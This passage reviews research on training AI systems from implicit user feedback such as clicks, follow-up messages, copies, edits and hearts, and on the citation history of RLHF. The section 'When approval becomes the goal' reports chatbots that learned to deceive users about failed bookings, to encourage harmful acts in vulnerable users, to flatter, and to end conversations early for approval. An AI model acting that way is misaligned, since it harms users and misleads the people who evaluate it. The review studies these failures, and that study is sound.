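For *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of students answering questions with Google. The students looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked the first far more. To check whether this was because the first result was better, the researchers secretly swapped the two for some students, who still clicked the top result more often. This suggests that they trusted Google's ranking.

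Joachims and colleagues treated clicks as comparisons. Someone who skips the first two results and clicks the third has probably seen all three and preferred the third despite its lower rank. These comparisons agreed with people's explicit judgements of relevance about 80% of the time. But they only favour lower results over higher ones, so they cannot be used to confirm that the current order is right.

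Another approach keeps the click counts but corrects them for rank. It assumes that people click a result if they look at it and find it relevant:

$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{look} \mid \text{rank}) \times P(\text{relevant})$$

Inverse propensity weighting divides each click by the chance that a person looked at the result, called the propensity. If 90% of people look at the first result and 30% look at the fifth, a click on the first is divided by 0.9 and a click on the fifth by 0.3.

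| Page | Rank | People who would find it relevant | Clicks in 1,000 searches | Corrected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30% | 270 | 300 |
| B | 5 | 60% | 180 | 600 |

Page A gets more clicks, but the corrected numbers show that page B is relevant to twice as many people. *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2017) proposed estimating the propensities by swapping results between ranks at random. A page is equally relevant wherever it appears, so any change in its clicks must come from the rank.

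The correction adds noise. If only 2% of people look at the tenth result, each click there counts as 50, including accidental ones. This simple formula also leaves out trust, because it assumes that people who look at a result judge it the same way at every rank.

### Early training on conversations

A chatbot usually gives one answer at a time, so there is no skipped result to compare it with. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) instead calculated rewards from cues in the conversation, such as its length and the sentiment of the user's replies. They calculated the rewards after the conversations were recorded, so they could test several on the same recordings.

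The chatbots learned only from these recordings, which contain no reactions to replies that nobody had tried. To stop a chatbot from drifting towards such replies, the researchers subtracted a penalty from its reward:

$$r - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original language model and $\pi$ is the model being trained. If training makes reply $y$ ten times as likely after message $x$, the penalty is 0.23 at $\beta = 0.1$. RLHF commonly uses the same kind of penalty. In live conversations with new people, the resulting chatbots did better than ones trained with earlier methods for learning from fixed data.

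The cues are ambiguous. A user who writes about a death in the family will sound sad however good the chatbot's replies are, and a long conversation may mean that the user is enjoying it or that the chatbot keeps getting something wrong.

### What the next message reveals

Newer systems use a language model to interpret what the user writes next. *UPSHIFT* (2026) states the assumption behind this. If $R$ is the user's satisfaction and the user's message contains feedback, then on average

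$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(\text{next answer}) - R(\text{previous answer})\right] > 0$$

The assumption that people give feedback to get a better answer can fail in a particular conversation. The model may misunderstand the message, or the user may have changed goals or only be moving on to the next part of the task.

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) searched LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, for follow-up messages that give feedback on the model's replies. They read 223 conversations and found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of them.

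| Kind of feedback | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | The user asks for the same thing in other words | 37 |
| Request for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Complaint with a correction | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Complaint without a correction | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praise | "Thank you" | 9 |

Of these, a rephrased question is the closest to implicit feedback, because the user may not mean it as a judgement.

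Estimates of how common these messages are differ widely, even for the same data. WildChat is a collection of conversations that people shared in exchange for free use of a chatbot. In 34 of these conversations, annotated by hand, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. For *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. It labelled 17% negative, 1% positive and 82% neutral.

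The main reason is probably that the two groups counted different things. The hand annotation included rephrasing and requests for clarification, while Peng and colleagues' first count included only messages that clearly expressed a judgement. The two groups can also give the same message opposite labels. Don-Yehiya and colleagues treat a request for clarification as mildly negative because the answer left something out, while Peng and colleagues treat a relevant follow-up question as positive because the user is engaged.

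Automatic labelling adds further errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' software flagged 134 passages in the conversations they had read. By their own standard, 58 of these were real feedback, which was 57% of the feedback in those conversations. The other 76 were false alarms, though the researchers considered many of these debatable. The software did not confuse praise with complaints there. They then ran it on the whole collection and obtained 173,859 examples. If the error rate stayed the same, about 99,000 of those were not feedback.

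With a better prompt, the software in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* was correct for 61% of the messages it flagged in the fully annotated conversations, but it found only 36% of the feedback. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) has the labelling model exclude small talk and new questions, and turn the remaining feedback into instructions for revising the first answer. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) uses a scale from 0 for a wrong answer to 100 for an exactly right one, with "unclear" as another option.

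### Whether training on these messages helps

Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned three small language models on 8,448 examples with positive feedback. A human annotator preferred the fine-tuned models' answers to those of the original models in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. The original models had not been trained as chat assistants, so some of the gain could have come from seeing examples of chats, whether or not the feedback on them was positive.

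*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* makes a stricter comparison. The researchers had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to users' requests, then trained two smaller models on these answers. In one version, GPT-4o-mini also saw the user's complaint about the original answer. Another version used no new answers and instead used KTO, a method that makes praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely. The table gives the results for WildChat; higher scores are better.

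| Training data | Vicuna, short questions | Vicuna, complex questions | Mistral, short questions | Mistral, complex questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praised and criticised answers (KTO) | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

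Using the content of complaints gave the best results on short questions, but on complex ones it did worse than using new answers written without feedback. The researchers suggest that the complex questions already contained clear instructions, and that training a model to guess unstated wishes made it follow instructions less closely. For example, a user might ask for a two-line summary, then complain that it has no dates. A model trained to include dates from the start may add details that the next user does not want.

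Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, replied that the feedback is useful but the usual evaluation misses its benefits. They asked two models to revise 1,000 answers from real chats, with and without the user's feedback. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it. The smaller model's rate rose from 26% to 53% with the feedback.

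They then took the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem and asked a strong language model which revision was better. It chose the fixed answer in only 34% of these cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. It seemed to favor changes in style, and a model that cannot find an error by itself may also fail to recognize a correction.

The reply is convincing about the weakness of automatic judges but less so about the size of the benefit. In the real chats, "fixed" meant that the revision did what the feedback asked, which is easier for a model that has read the feedback. The automatic check for this also agreed poorly with human annotators, though it agreed well with them in a more controlled test, where the researchers put known errors into good answers. In that test, feedback raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller one's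 from 43% to 78%. Even telling the model only that its answer was wrong helped somewhat. Both experiments tested how well models revise an answer on the spot, and neither involved training a model.

They also used a language model to separate feedback that would apply to everybody from personal preferences, and it classed only 48% as general. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has given useful information about themselves, but a model should not learn to make every pasta recipe vegan.

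### A reward model from 186,000 reactions

Peng and colleagues used follow-up messages to train a reward model instead of training a chatbot on them directly. They sorted reactions into rejection, correction, engagement and satisfaction, numbered from 1 to 4, and left out the ones that remained ambiguous. For each answer, the model estimates the probability that the reaction $y$ lies above each level, and its score is

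$$R = 1 + P(y>1) + P(y>2) + P(y>3)$$

If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. A user's reaction to a single answer is enough for training, so nobody has to compare two answers.

Trained on 186,000 reactions, the reward model did about as well as reward models trained on human comparisons. It was worse than most of them on one standard test and better on another that checks whether a model prefers correct answers to stylish ones. With the same amount of data, reactions from ten times as many users gave better results. Peng and colleagues then used the reward model to train Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, on answers that Llama produced during training. Llama's average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when it was trained with an existing reward model.

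Users also complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a harmful request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. The correction raised the share of harmful requests for which a version of the reward model preferred a refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. But the share of harmless requests for which it preferred a helpful answer to a refusal fell from 97% to 72%, so the safer model also favoured more refusals that users would have good reason to complain about.

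### Answers that nobody copied

Many users write nothing after an answer, so the only feedback is whether they copied or shared it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* presents ImplicitRM, a method for learning from this feedback. It assumes that a user copies an answer only if they like it and are inclined to act. People often copy a good factual answer into a document but rarely copy a pleasant reply in a casual chat, so not copying is much stronger evidence that the user didn't like the answer in the factual case.

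This gives four groups of answers. If $p$ is the probability that the user likes the answer and $t$ is the probability that they are inclined to act, then for an answer that nobody copied

$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

The table shows the four groups for two uncopied answers that each had a 60% chance of being liked. $t$ is 0.3 for the casual reply and 0.9 for the factual answer.

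| Group | Copied? | Casual reply | Factual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked, user inclined to act | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| Liked, user not inclined to act | No | 51% | 13% |
| Disliked, user inclined to act | No | 15% | 78% |
| Disliked, user not inclined to act | No | 34% | 9% |

The missing copy lowers the chance that the user liked the casual reply from 60% to 51%, and the chance that they liked the factual answer to 13%. ImplicitRM repeats three steps:

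1. One network estimates $p$ for each answer, and another estimates $t$.
2. The program calculates the probability of each group, as in the table.
3. It trains the first network towards the total for the "liked" groups and the second towards the total for the "inclined to act" groups.

The casual reply thus enters training as 51% liked, where a simpler method would count it as disliked.

The logs only show how often people copy answers. A copying rate of 18% could mean that 60% of users like an answer and 30% of those copy it, or that 90% like it and 20% of those copy it. The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that the group probabilities are correct. A search engine's developers can measure propensity separately by moving a page to another rank, but a chatbot's developers have no equally simple way to change how inclined people are to copy an answer while keeping the answer the same.

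The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three datasets of rated answers by hiding the ratings and simulating the copying. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true ratings that each method explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every uncopied answer as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
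| Best competing method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The version of inverse propensity weighting tested did badly because it still counted every answer that users didn't copy as a dislike. ImplicitRM's advantage over the simplest method was largest when users reacted to few of the answers they liked. The researchers also used the reward models to train a chatbot to respond safely. On one set of harmful requests, 92.6% of its answers were safe with ImplicitRM, compared with 90.6% for the best competing method and 83.8% for the simplest.

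These results support counting some uncopied answers as liked. They are weaker evidence that the method can handle differences between factual answers and casual chat, because the chance of a simulated reaction depended on whether the user liked the answer, not directly on the kind of conversation. Real logs would also contain accidental copies and copies made to show a friend a bad answer.

### Edits and accepted suggestions

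Editing a response gives more information than copying it because an edit shows what the user wanted changed. A customer service worker might correct two sentences in a draft reply and send it. The edited reply is probably not the best possible one, so it would be a mistake to train a model to imitate it exactly. In *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) assume only that the edited text is better than the draft. Bajcsy and colleagues' robot learns from a push in much the same way.

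Joachims, who led the eye-tracking study of clicks, is also one of the researchers here. They measure how useful an edit is by the share, $\alpha$, of the possible improvement that it achieves:

$$R(\text{edit}) - R(\text{draft}) \ge \alpha\left[R(\text{best}) - R(\text{draft})\right]$$

If the draft is worth 4 to the user, the edited version 7 and the best possible reply 10, then $\alpha$ is 0.5. The algorithm does not require the value of $\alpha$. The proof gives an upper limit on how far the model's answers fall short of the best ones on average. Halving $\alpha$ doubles this limit, and edits that make the text worse also raise it.

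The CoRLL algorithm generates several drafts, shows the user the one it rates highest, and uses DPO to make the user's edited version more likely relative to the draft. On three standard benchmarks, it learned faster than conventional RLHF, even when the edits were small or noisy. A user who edits a draft supplies a good alternative directly, whereas in conventional RLHF the model generates both of the texts being compared and can take a long time to produce a good alternative by chance.

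Edits can still be misleading feedback. If the worker adds a customer's name or a discount that was not in the model's input, the new version is better for this customer, but a model that learned to invent such details would be worse.

Code editors have an even simpler signal, because programmers either accept a suggested line or keep typing. Cursor, a company that makes such an editor, described its training in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025). In its simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

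$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model should therefore show a suggestion only if the programmer has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. Cursor reported that its new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Acceptance does not prove the code was right, since a programmer may accept a line and find a bug in it a week later.

### When approval becomes the goal

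*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot to earn more heart reactions. The paper calls the hearts implicit feedback, although tapping one is deliberate and therefore explicit. Only about 0.1% of answers received a heart. A reward model predicted the chance of a heart, and across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's predictions correlated strongly with changes in how many hearts people gave ($r = 0.95$).

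Meta combined this reward with existing ones for helpfulness and safety, then tested the results on its users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain was a rise from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 answers. Users often gave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye too early, sometimes several times in a row. Lowering the weight on hearts prevented the repeated goodbyes but also lost most of the gain. The reward model also penalised some justified refusals, and filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward.

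A chatbot can do more harm if it learns to influence the people who rate it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this on simulated users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which is again explicit feedback. They trained Llama 3 8B, which already had safety training, in repeated rounds of KTO. The chatbot learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded when the booking system had failed, because users could not see the error and rated the chatbot well. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence if the user wanted encouragement.

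In another version of the therapy task, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from background information and encouraged them, while it gave the others appropriate advice. The ratings of the other 98% did not prevent this because the chatbot could treat the two groups differently. Suppose encouragement earns +1 from the 2% and −1 from everybody else, while appropriate advice earns +1 from everybody else. A chatbot that encouraged everyone would average −0.96, but one that can tell the users apart can earn +1 from both groups, however small the vulnerable one is.

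The experiments made this easier than it would be in practice, because another language model wrote the background information and had instructions to make the vulnerable users seem gullible or dependent. The ratings were also simulated, so the experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it happens with real users.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. It began to withdraw the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Results from its standard evaluations and a trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model was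 slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreement and released the update anyway. It later added such tests and said it would treat problems of this kind as a reason to block a release.

The evidence on remedies is not very encouraging. Williams and colleagues mixed safety data into the training, which did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. A developer who relied on those scores would have underestimated the problem. The researchers also used language models to remove problematic conversations before each round of training. This worked better, but in some cases the chatbot learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed. Ordinary tests for flattery and toxic language often rated the manipulative chatbots no worse than the original.

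Han and colleagues suggest rewarding a chatbot for hearts only when its answer is already very helpful, so that it could say goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle. They had not tested this. It would probably reduce empty friendliness, but it could still reward a false booking confirmation, which looks helpful to anyone who cannot see the error.

### What users know about the use of their chats

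People whose conversations are in WildChat agreed to share them in exchange for free access. Users of commercial chatbots often have to find a setting to avoid sharing theirs. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six large American developers and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. OpenAI lets ChatGPT users opt out, but it warned on its 2025 help pages that it could still train on a whole conversation if the user rated an answer in it.

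Users who ignore a rating button can still hardly avoid giving feedback in the conversation, because correcting a mistake is part of getting the task done. The messages that explain what went wrong may also be the most personal. For example, someone who corrects a chatbot's medical advice may have to mention their diagnosis.

People as well as software may read these messages. Drawing on leaked documents, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some chats contained sensitive personal information. The European Union's ban on emotion recognition at work does not cover written messages, so EU users depend mainly on data protection law. According to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, the EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that the company that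 collects the data must inform users.

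## How research communities used or missed each other's findings

A search engine that corrects clicks for rank and a cartoon dog that estimates how often its trainer stays silent have a similar problem, because a missing response can mean several things. The researchers who built them worked in different fields and published at different conferences. The main RLHF papers, which came later, cite some of this work but not all of it.

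### Separate fields with similar problems

The term "interactive machine learning" goes back at least to 2003, when Jerry Fails and Dan Olsen presented Crayons at the Intelligent User Interfaces conference. A designer using the tool painted over part of a picture, for example to mark skin, saw how a classifier labelled the rest, and then painted over its mistakes. In 2014, Saleema Amershi, Maya Cakmak, Bradley Knox and Todd Kulesza reviewed the field in *AI Magazine* and argued that developers should study the people who teach a system as closely as the algorithm. Some of their evidence came from Andrea Thomaz's experiments with Sophie, and Knox had built TAMER, so interactive machine learning already overlapped with research on teachable robots.

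| Field | Typical conference | Main aim | Usual word for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive machine learning | Intelligent User Interfaces | Let people without technical training build and correct a model | End user |
| Human-robot interaction | Human-Robot Interaction | Build robots that ordinary people can teach and work with | Teacher or trainer |
| Information retrieval | SIGIR | Improve search results using records of what people do | User |
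| Brain-computer interfaces | Neural engineering and rehabilitation meetings | Control devices with signals from the body or brain | Participant |
| Alignment research | NeurIPS | Make AI systems pursue what people want | Labeller or overseer |

Individual papers were even more scattered than the table suggests. Knox and Stone presented their 2009 paper on TAMER at a conference on knowledge capture. Patrick Pilarski and colleagues, who trained the controller of a prosthetic arm with rewards from a person, presented their work at a conference on rehabilitation robotics in 2011. Joachims's first paper on learning from clicks appeared at a data-mining conference. A researcher who followed only one of these conferences would have missed most of this work.

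### What the 2017 paper took from earlier work

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared pairs of video clips lasting one or two seconds, and the researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model.

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as work by Riad Akrour and colleagues from 2012 and 2014, and that their way of asking for comparisons closely followed Aaron Wilson and colleagues (2012). Akrour's group had asked people to compare whole runs of behaviour. Christiano's group used short clips instead and collected about a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times as much human time. Wilson's group had tested their method only on simulated answers.

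The 2017 paper also cites TAMER, COACH and Pilarski's prosthetic arm, but Christiano's team had reasons not to use their methods. With COACH and the prosthetic arm, the agent learned only while a trainer was giving feedback, and an agent needs thousands of hours of experience to play Atari games well. The team estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. At the same wage, a thousand hours of watching would cost over $7,000. TAMER was closer to the team's approach because it also learned a model of the person's responses, but they noted that its designers had used it only for much simpler tasks, which an agent could learn fairly quickly.

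RLHF's best-known founding paper cites work on interactive reinforcement learning, including a 2016 paper that Jan Leike, one of its authors, had co-written for a workshop called "Future of Interactive Learning Machines". But it cites work on algorithms and leaves out the studies of how people teach, such as those of Cobot and Sophie's Kitchen. It also cites the COACH paper, which Loftin and Peng helped to write, but not their own papers on silence.

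### Fewer links in the language-model papers

Three later papers from OpenAI applied the method to language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) trained a model to continue stories in a given style and to summarise text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) focused on summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to a broad range of requests and produced InstructGPT. The table shows how the four papers used some of the earlier research.

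| Earlier research | Christiano and colleagues | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour's group on learning from preferences | Basis of the method | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited |
| TAMER and COACH | Cited as a contrast | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited |
| Cobot and Sophie's Kitchen | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited |
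| Joachims on clicks | Not cited | Not cited | Cited as earlier reward modelling | Not cited |
| Jaques's group on implicit preferences in dialogue | Not yet published | Source of a penalty | Source of a penalty | Cited as related work |
| Jeon, Milli and Dragan on feedback as choice | Not yet published | Not yet published | Cited as a future direction | Not cited |

Ziegler's team mentioned "a long history" of learning reward models through interaction, but their examples were all from 2017 and 2018. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that RLHF was originally developed for simulated robots and Atari games, and traced it to Christiano's paper and a 2018 follow-up.

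Christiano co-wrote all four papers, so the later teams must have known at least some of the older work. They may have thought citing the 2017 paper was enough. But a reader who started with InstructGPT would have had to follow the references back five years to learn about TAMER.

Stiennon's team traced their reward model to learning to rank, a branch of information retrieval in which software learns to order search results. They cited Joachims's 2002 and 2005 papers on clicks as implicit feedback. The connection makes sense mathematically because Joachims had treated clicks as comparisons between pages, much like a labeller's choice between two summaries.

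Research on implicit feedback also contributed to RLHF through the penalty that keeps a language model close to its original version. Jaques used this penalty in 2017 to train models that generate sequences such as melodies, and in 2019 to train chatbots on cues in users' conversations. Ziegler's team credited both papers, and Stiennon's team credited the 2019 paper. Both teams adopted the penalty but continued to train on deliberate comparisons.

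### What carried over and what dropped out

RLHF kept the idea of learning a model of human judgement, as TAMER does, and the assumption that people choose better options more often. Christiano and colleagues took their formula for this assumption from statistics and psychology, citing Bradley and Terry's 1952 work on paired comparisons and later work by Luce and Shepard.

Their model of the trainer was very simple. They assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, whatever the clips show. If the ordinary formula gives a probability $P$ that the person prefers the first clip, the corrected probability is

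$$P' = 0.9\,P + 0.05$$

Even a far better clip then has at most a 95% chance of being chosen, so a few careless answers do less damage. But the assumed error rate is the same for every contractor, stage of training and kind of mistake. Ziegler's and Stiennon's teams did not include even this correction in their training formulas. None of the three teams tried to estimate a trainer's habits, which I-SABL does.

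Researchers almost stopped using silence as a signal. In the 2017 experiments, people could call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or say that they could not compare them, and the system then discarded the pair. Discarding these pairs is safe if people choose that option at random, but if they mostly choose it when both clips are bad, the system loses evidence that the clips are bad.

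Researchers also overlooked response time as a source of feedback. Christiano's team reported that contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, and used this to work out how much human time the experiments required. Their reward model learned only from the choice, so a confident answer after one second counted the same as a hesitant one after ten.

Training also became less interactive. When Christiano's team collected comparisons only at the start, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played the same rally over and over. They concluded that people should give feedback throughout training. Ziegler and colleagues confirmed this for summaries of Reddit posts, where labellers preferred the model trained with continuing feedback in 71% of comparisons. But a fault in any part of the continuous system stopped all of it, and the team often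 noticed poor labelling only after training had finished. They recommended collecting feedback in batches, which Stiennon and colleagues did. Most comparisons for InstructGPT were between outputs of models trained on demonstrations but not yet with reinforcement learning.

### Practical reasons for the gap

Much of the research on human trainers addressed problems that don't arise when paid labellers compare outputs. If a labeller must choose between two summaries before seeing the next pair, the system does not have to interpret silence. It also does not have to work out which action a late button press refers to, because each choice applies to the pair on the screen.

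People tend to judge an action against the agent's usual behaviour, the problem that led to COACH. Comparisons also reduce this problem. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a pairwise comparison shows the person the baseline and lets the researcher control it. Christiano's team chose comparisons for the simpler reason that people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

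The studies also differed greatly in scale. The Sophie experiment had 18 trainers and one cake recipe. Stiennon's team released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons, and Ouyang's team hired about 40 contractors to compare answers to tens of thousands of prompts. A developer could reasonably doubt that a habit observed in a virtual kitchen would also appear in people paid to judge summaries.

People's habits still affected their feedback when they were paid to compare outputs. In Ziegler's experiments, labellers preferred summaries that copied whole sentences over summaries written by people, and the model learned to copy. The team had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had said nothing about copying, and suspected that some looked for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm accuracy. When choosing the best of four summaries, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time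 but with the labellers only 46% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Like Sophie's trainers, these labellers did not use the feedback channel as its designers had intended. Stiennon's group, the next team, tried to change labellers' behaviour instead of modelling it. The group gave them detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and regularly told them how well they were doing. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%. These figures suggest that the training worked, but they come from choices between two summaries, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

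A company can train a few dozen contractors like this, but not millions of chatbot users. Training also changes whose judgement the model learns. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. Most of the prompts came from customers, but the contractors judged the answers, and the training data did not include customers' own reactions.

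Another incident in Ziegler's project shows the drawback of letting people respond only by rating. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward, and also reversed the penalty in a way that kept the text fluent. The labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model quickly learned to produce nothing else. The researchers were asleep and discovered this only when training had finished. They suggested giving labellers something like the cord that Toyota's factory workers can pull to stop a production line. Research on robots already treated stopping as a separate signal, and a few stops by labellers would have revealed the error much sooner than more ratings could.

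### Separate reading as another explanation

Practical reasons explain the choice of comparisons better than they explain some of the missing references. Ouyang's team described the design of interfaces for labellers as an open question and "an interesting human-computer interaction problem", but human-computer interaction researchers had already been working on closely related questions for almost twenty years.

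Changing names made older research harder to find. Christiano's team described learning from preferences and did not use the term RLHF. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, that term came into use only in 2021 and 2022, at first with much the same meaning as learning from preferences. Someone who searches for "RLHF" will therefore miss papers about shaping, human reward or teachable robots, even when they address the same problem.

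The neglect was mutual, so a reader could finish a survey on facial expressions or on reward models without learning much about the other subject. Kaufmann and colleagues compare their survey with others on neighbouring subjects, including one on social cues such as gestures and speech, one on brain signals, and one on interactive reinforcement learning from the viewpoint of human-computer interaction. By their assessment, none of these three covers reward modelling, although all appeared between 2020 and 2024, after Christiano's paper.

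Cost and convenience explain well why Christiano's team did not use TAMER or COACH, since the team knew about both and gave its reasons. It gave no comparable explanation for leaving out the research on silence or on trainers' habits. The team may have considered that research irrelevant or may not have known about it, and we can't tell which from a reference list.

### Two published histories

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) starts with the *Port-Royal Logic*, a French book from 1662 that discussed how to weigh a good outcome by its probability. It continues through Bentham's attempt to calculate pleasure and pain, Ramsey's work on belief and choice, and theories of utility and optimal control, and ends with deep reinforcement learning. Its reference list leaves out Cobot, TAMER and COACH, as well as the research on clicks,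 which Stiennon's team had named as a forerunner of their reward model.

Kaufmann and colleagues begin their history of RLHF with systems that learned directly from human rewards, first Cobot and TAMER and then COACH. They trace modern RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. They also describe RLHF as a sub-field of interactive reinforcement learning, which is hard to infer from the InstructGPT paper.

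These accounts differ partly because they answer different questions. Lambert and colleagues ask why anyone thinks a single number can represent what people value, and say they are not writing a survey. Kaufmann and colleagues want to classify methods. The 2017 paper supports parts of both histories, since it takes its choice formula from statistics and psychology and its procedure from Akrour and Wilson. But as a history of how researchers learned to train agents from people, Kaufmann and colleagues' account fits the citations better.

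Even Kaufmann and colleagues set the older methods aside after introducing them. They limit their survey to systems in which the agent does not have to wait for feedback and the person does not have to be constantly present. This rule excludes most research on live trainers. It is also somewhat inconsistent with their own list of feedback types, which includes facial reactions that require someone to keep watching.

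Lambert and colleagues ask, among other questions, whether labelling many examples in a row changes people's preferences, and whether workers follow their instructions or their own values. The missing literature could have helped with these questions. MacGlashan's dog experiment had shown that people's response to the same step depended on what they had watched before, and the Pac-Man experiment had tested how instructions changed the feedback people gave. Neither study involved language models, but both would have been useful starting points.

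They also criticise the habit of using page-viewing time, closed tabs or repeated questions to measure preference without asking how the measurement affects the system that learns from it. Lambert repeated this history in a later book chapter. *The Nature of Preferences* describes RLHF as a combination of three areas: the study of preferences in philosophy and the social sciences, reinforcement learning and optimal control, and modern deep learning. It does not treat interactive machine learning as a separate area.

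### A workshop in July 2023

A one-day workshop at the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *Interactive Learning with Implicit Human Feedback*, aimed to bring these communities together. Four of its six organisers had worked on prominent methods for learning from implicit feedback. Akanksha Saran had studied gaze, Anca Dragan had studied physical corrections and how to model feedback as a choice, and Tengyang Xie and John Langford had developed interaction-grounded learning with Saran and others.

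The invited speakers included Knox, who talked about learning from facial reactions, and Jonathan Grizou, who talked about the consistency principle behind his calibration-free brain-computer interface. The organisers also invited language-model researchers, among them Sam Bowman of New York University and Anthropic. But Bowman sat on the morning panel, and Knox, Dragan and Langford sat on the afternoon one. Only Keerthana Gopalakrishnan was on both.

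The organisers proposed eight questions for discussion, including when an agent can learn from signals whose meaning it does not initially know, how it should handle changing preferences, and how much it should learn about people in general before adapting to one person. They also asked how machine-learning researchers could make wider use of design methods from human-computer interaction. These questions show that the organisers had noticed the gap between the fields and considered the central problems unsolved.

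The accepted papers covered a narrower range of topics than the invitation, which had mentioned speech, eye movements, facial expressions and gestures. Judging by their titles, only one of the 38 papers studied a nonverbal signal of this kind, using eye gaze to improve imitation learning. A paper on controlling bionic limbs might also count if the definition is broad. Ten titles contained "human feedback" or "preference", and several of those papers were about mathematical guarantees or choosing which questions to ask.

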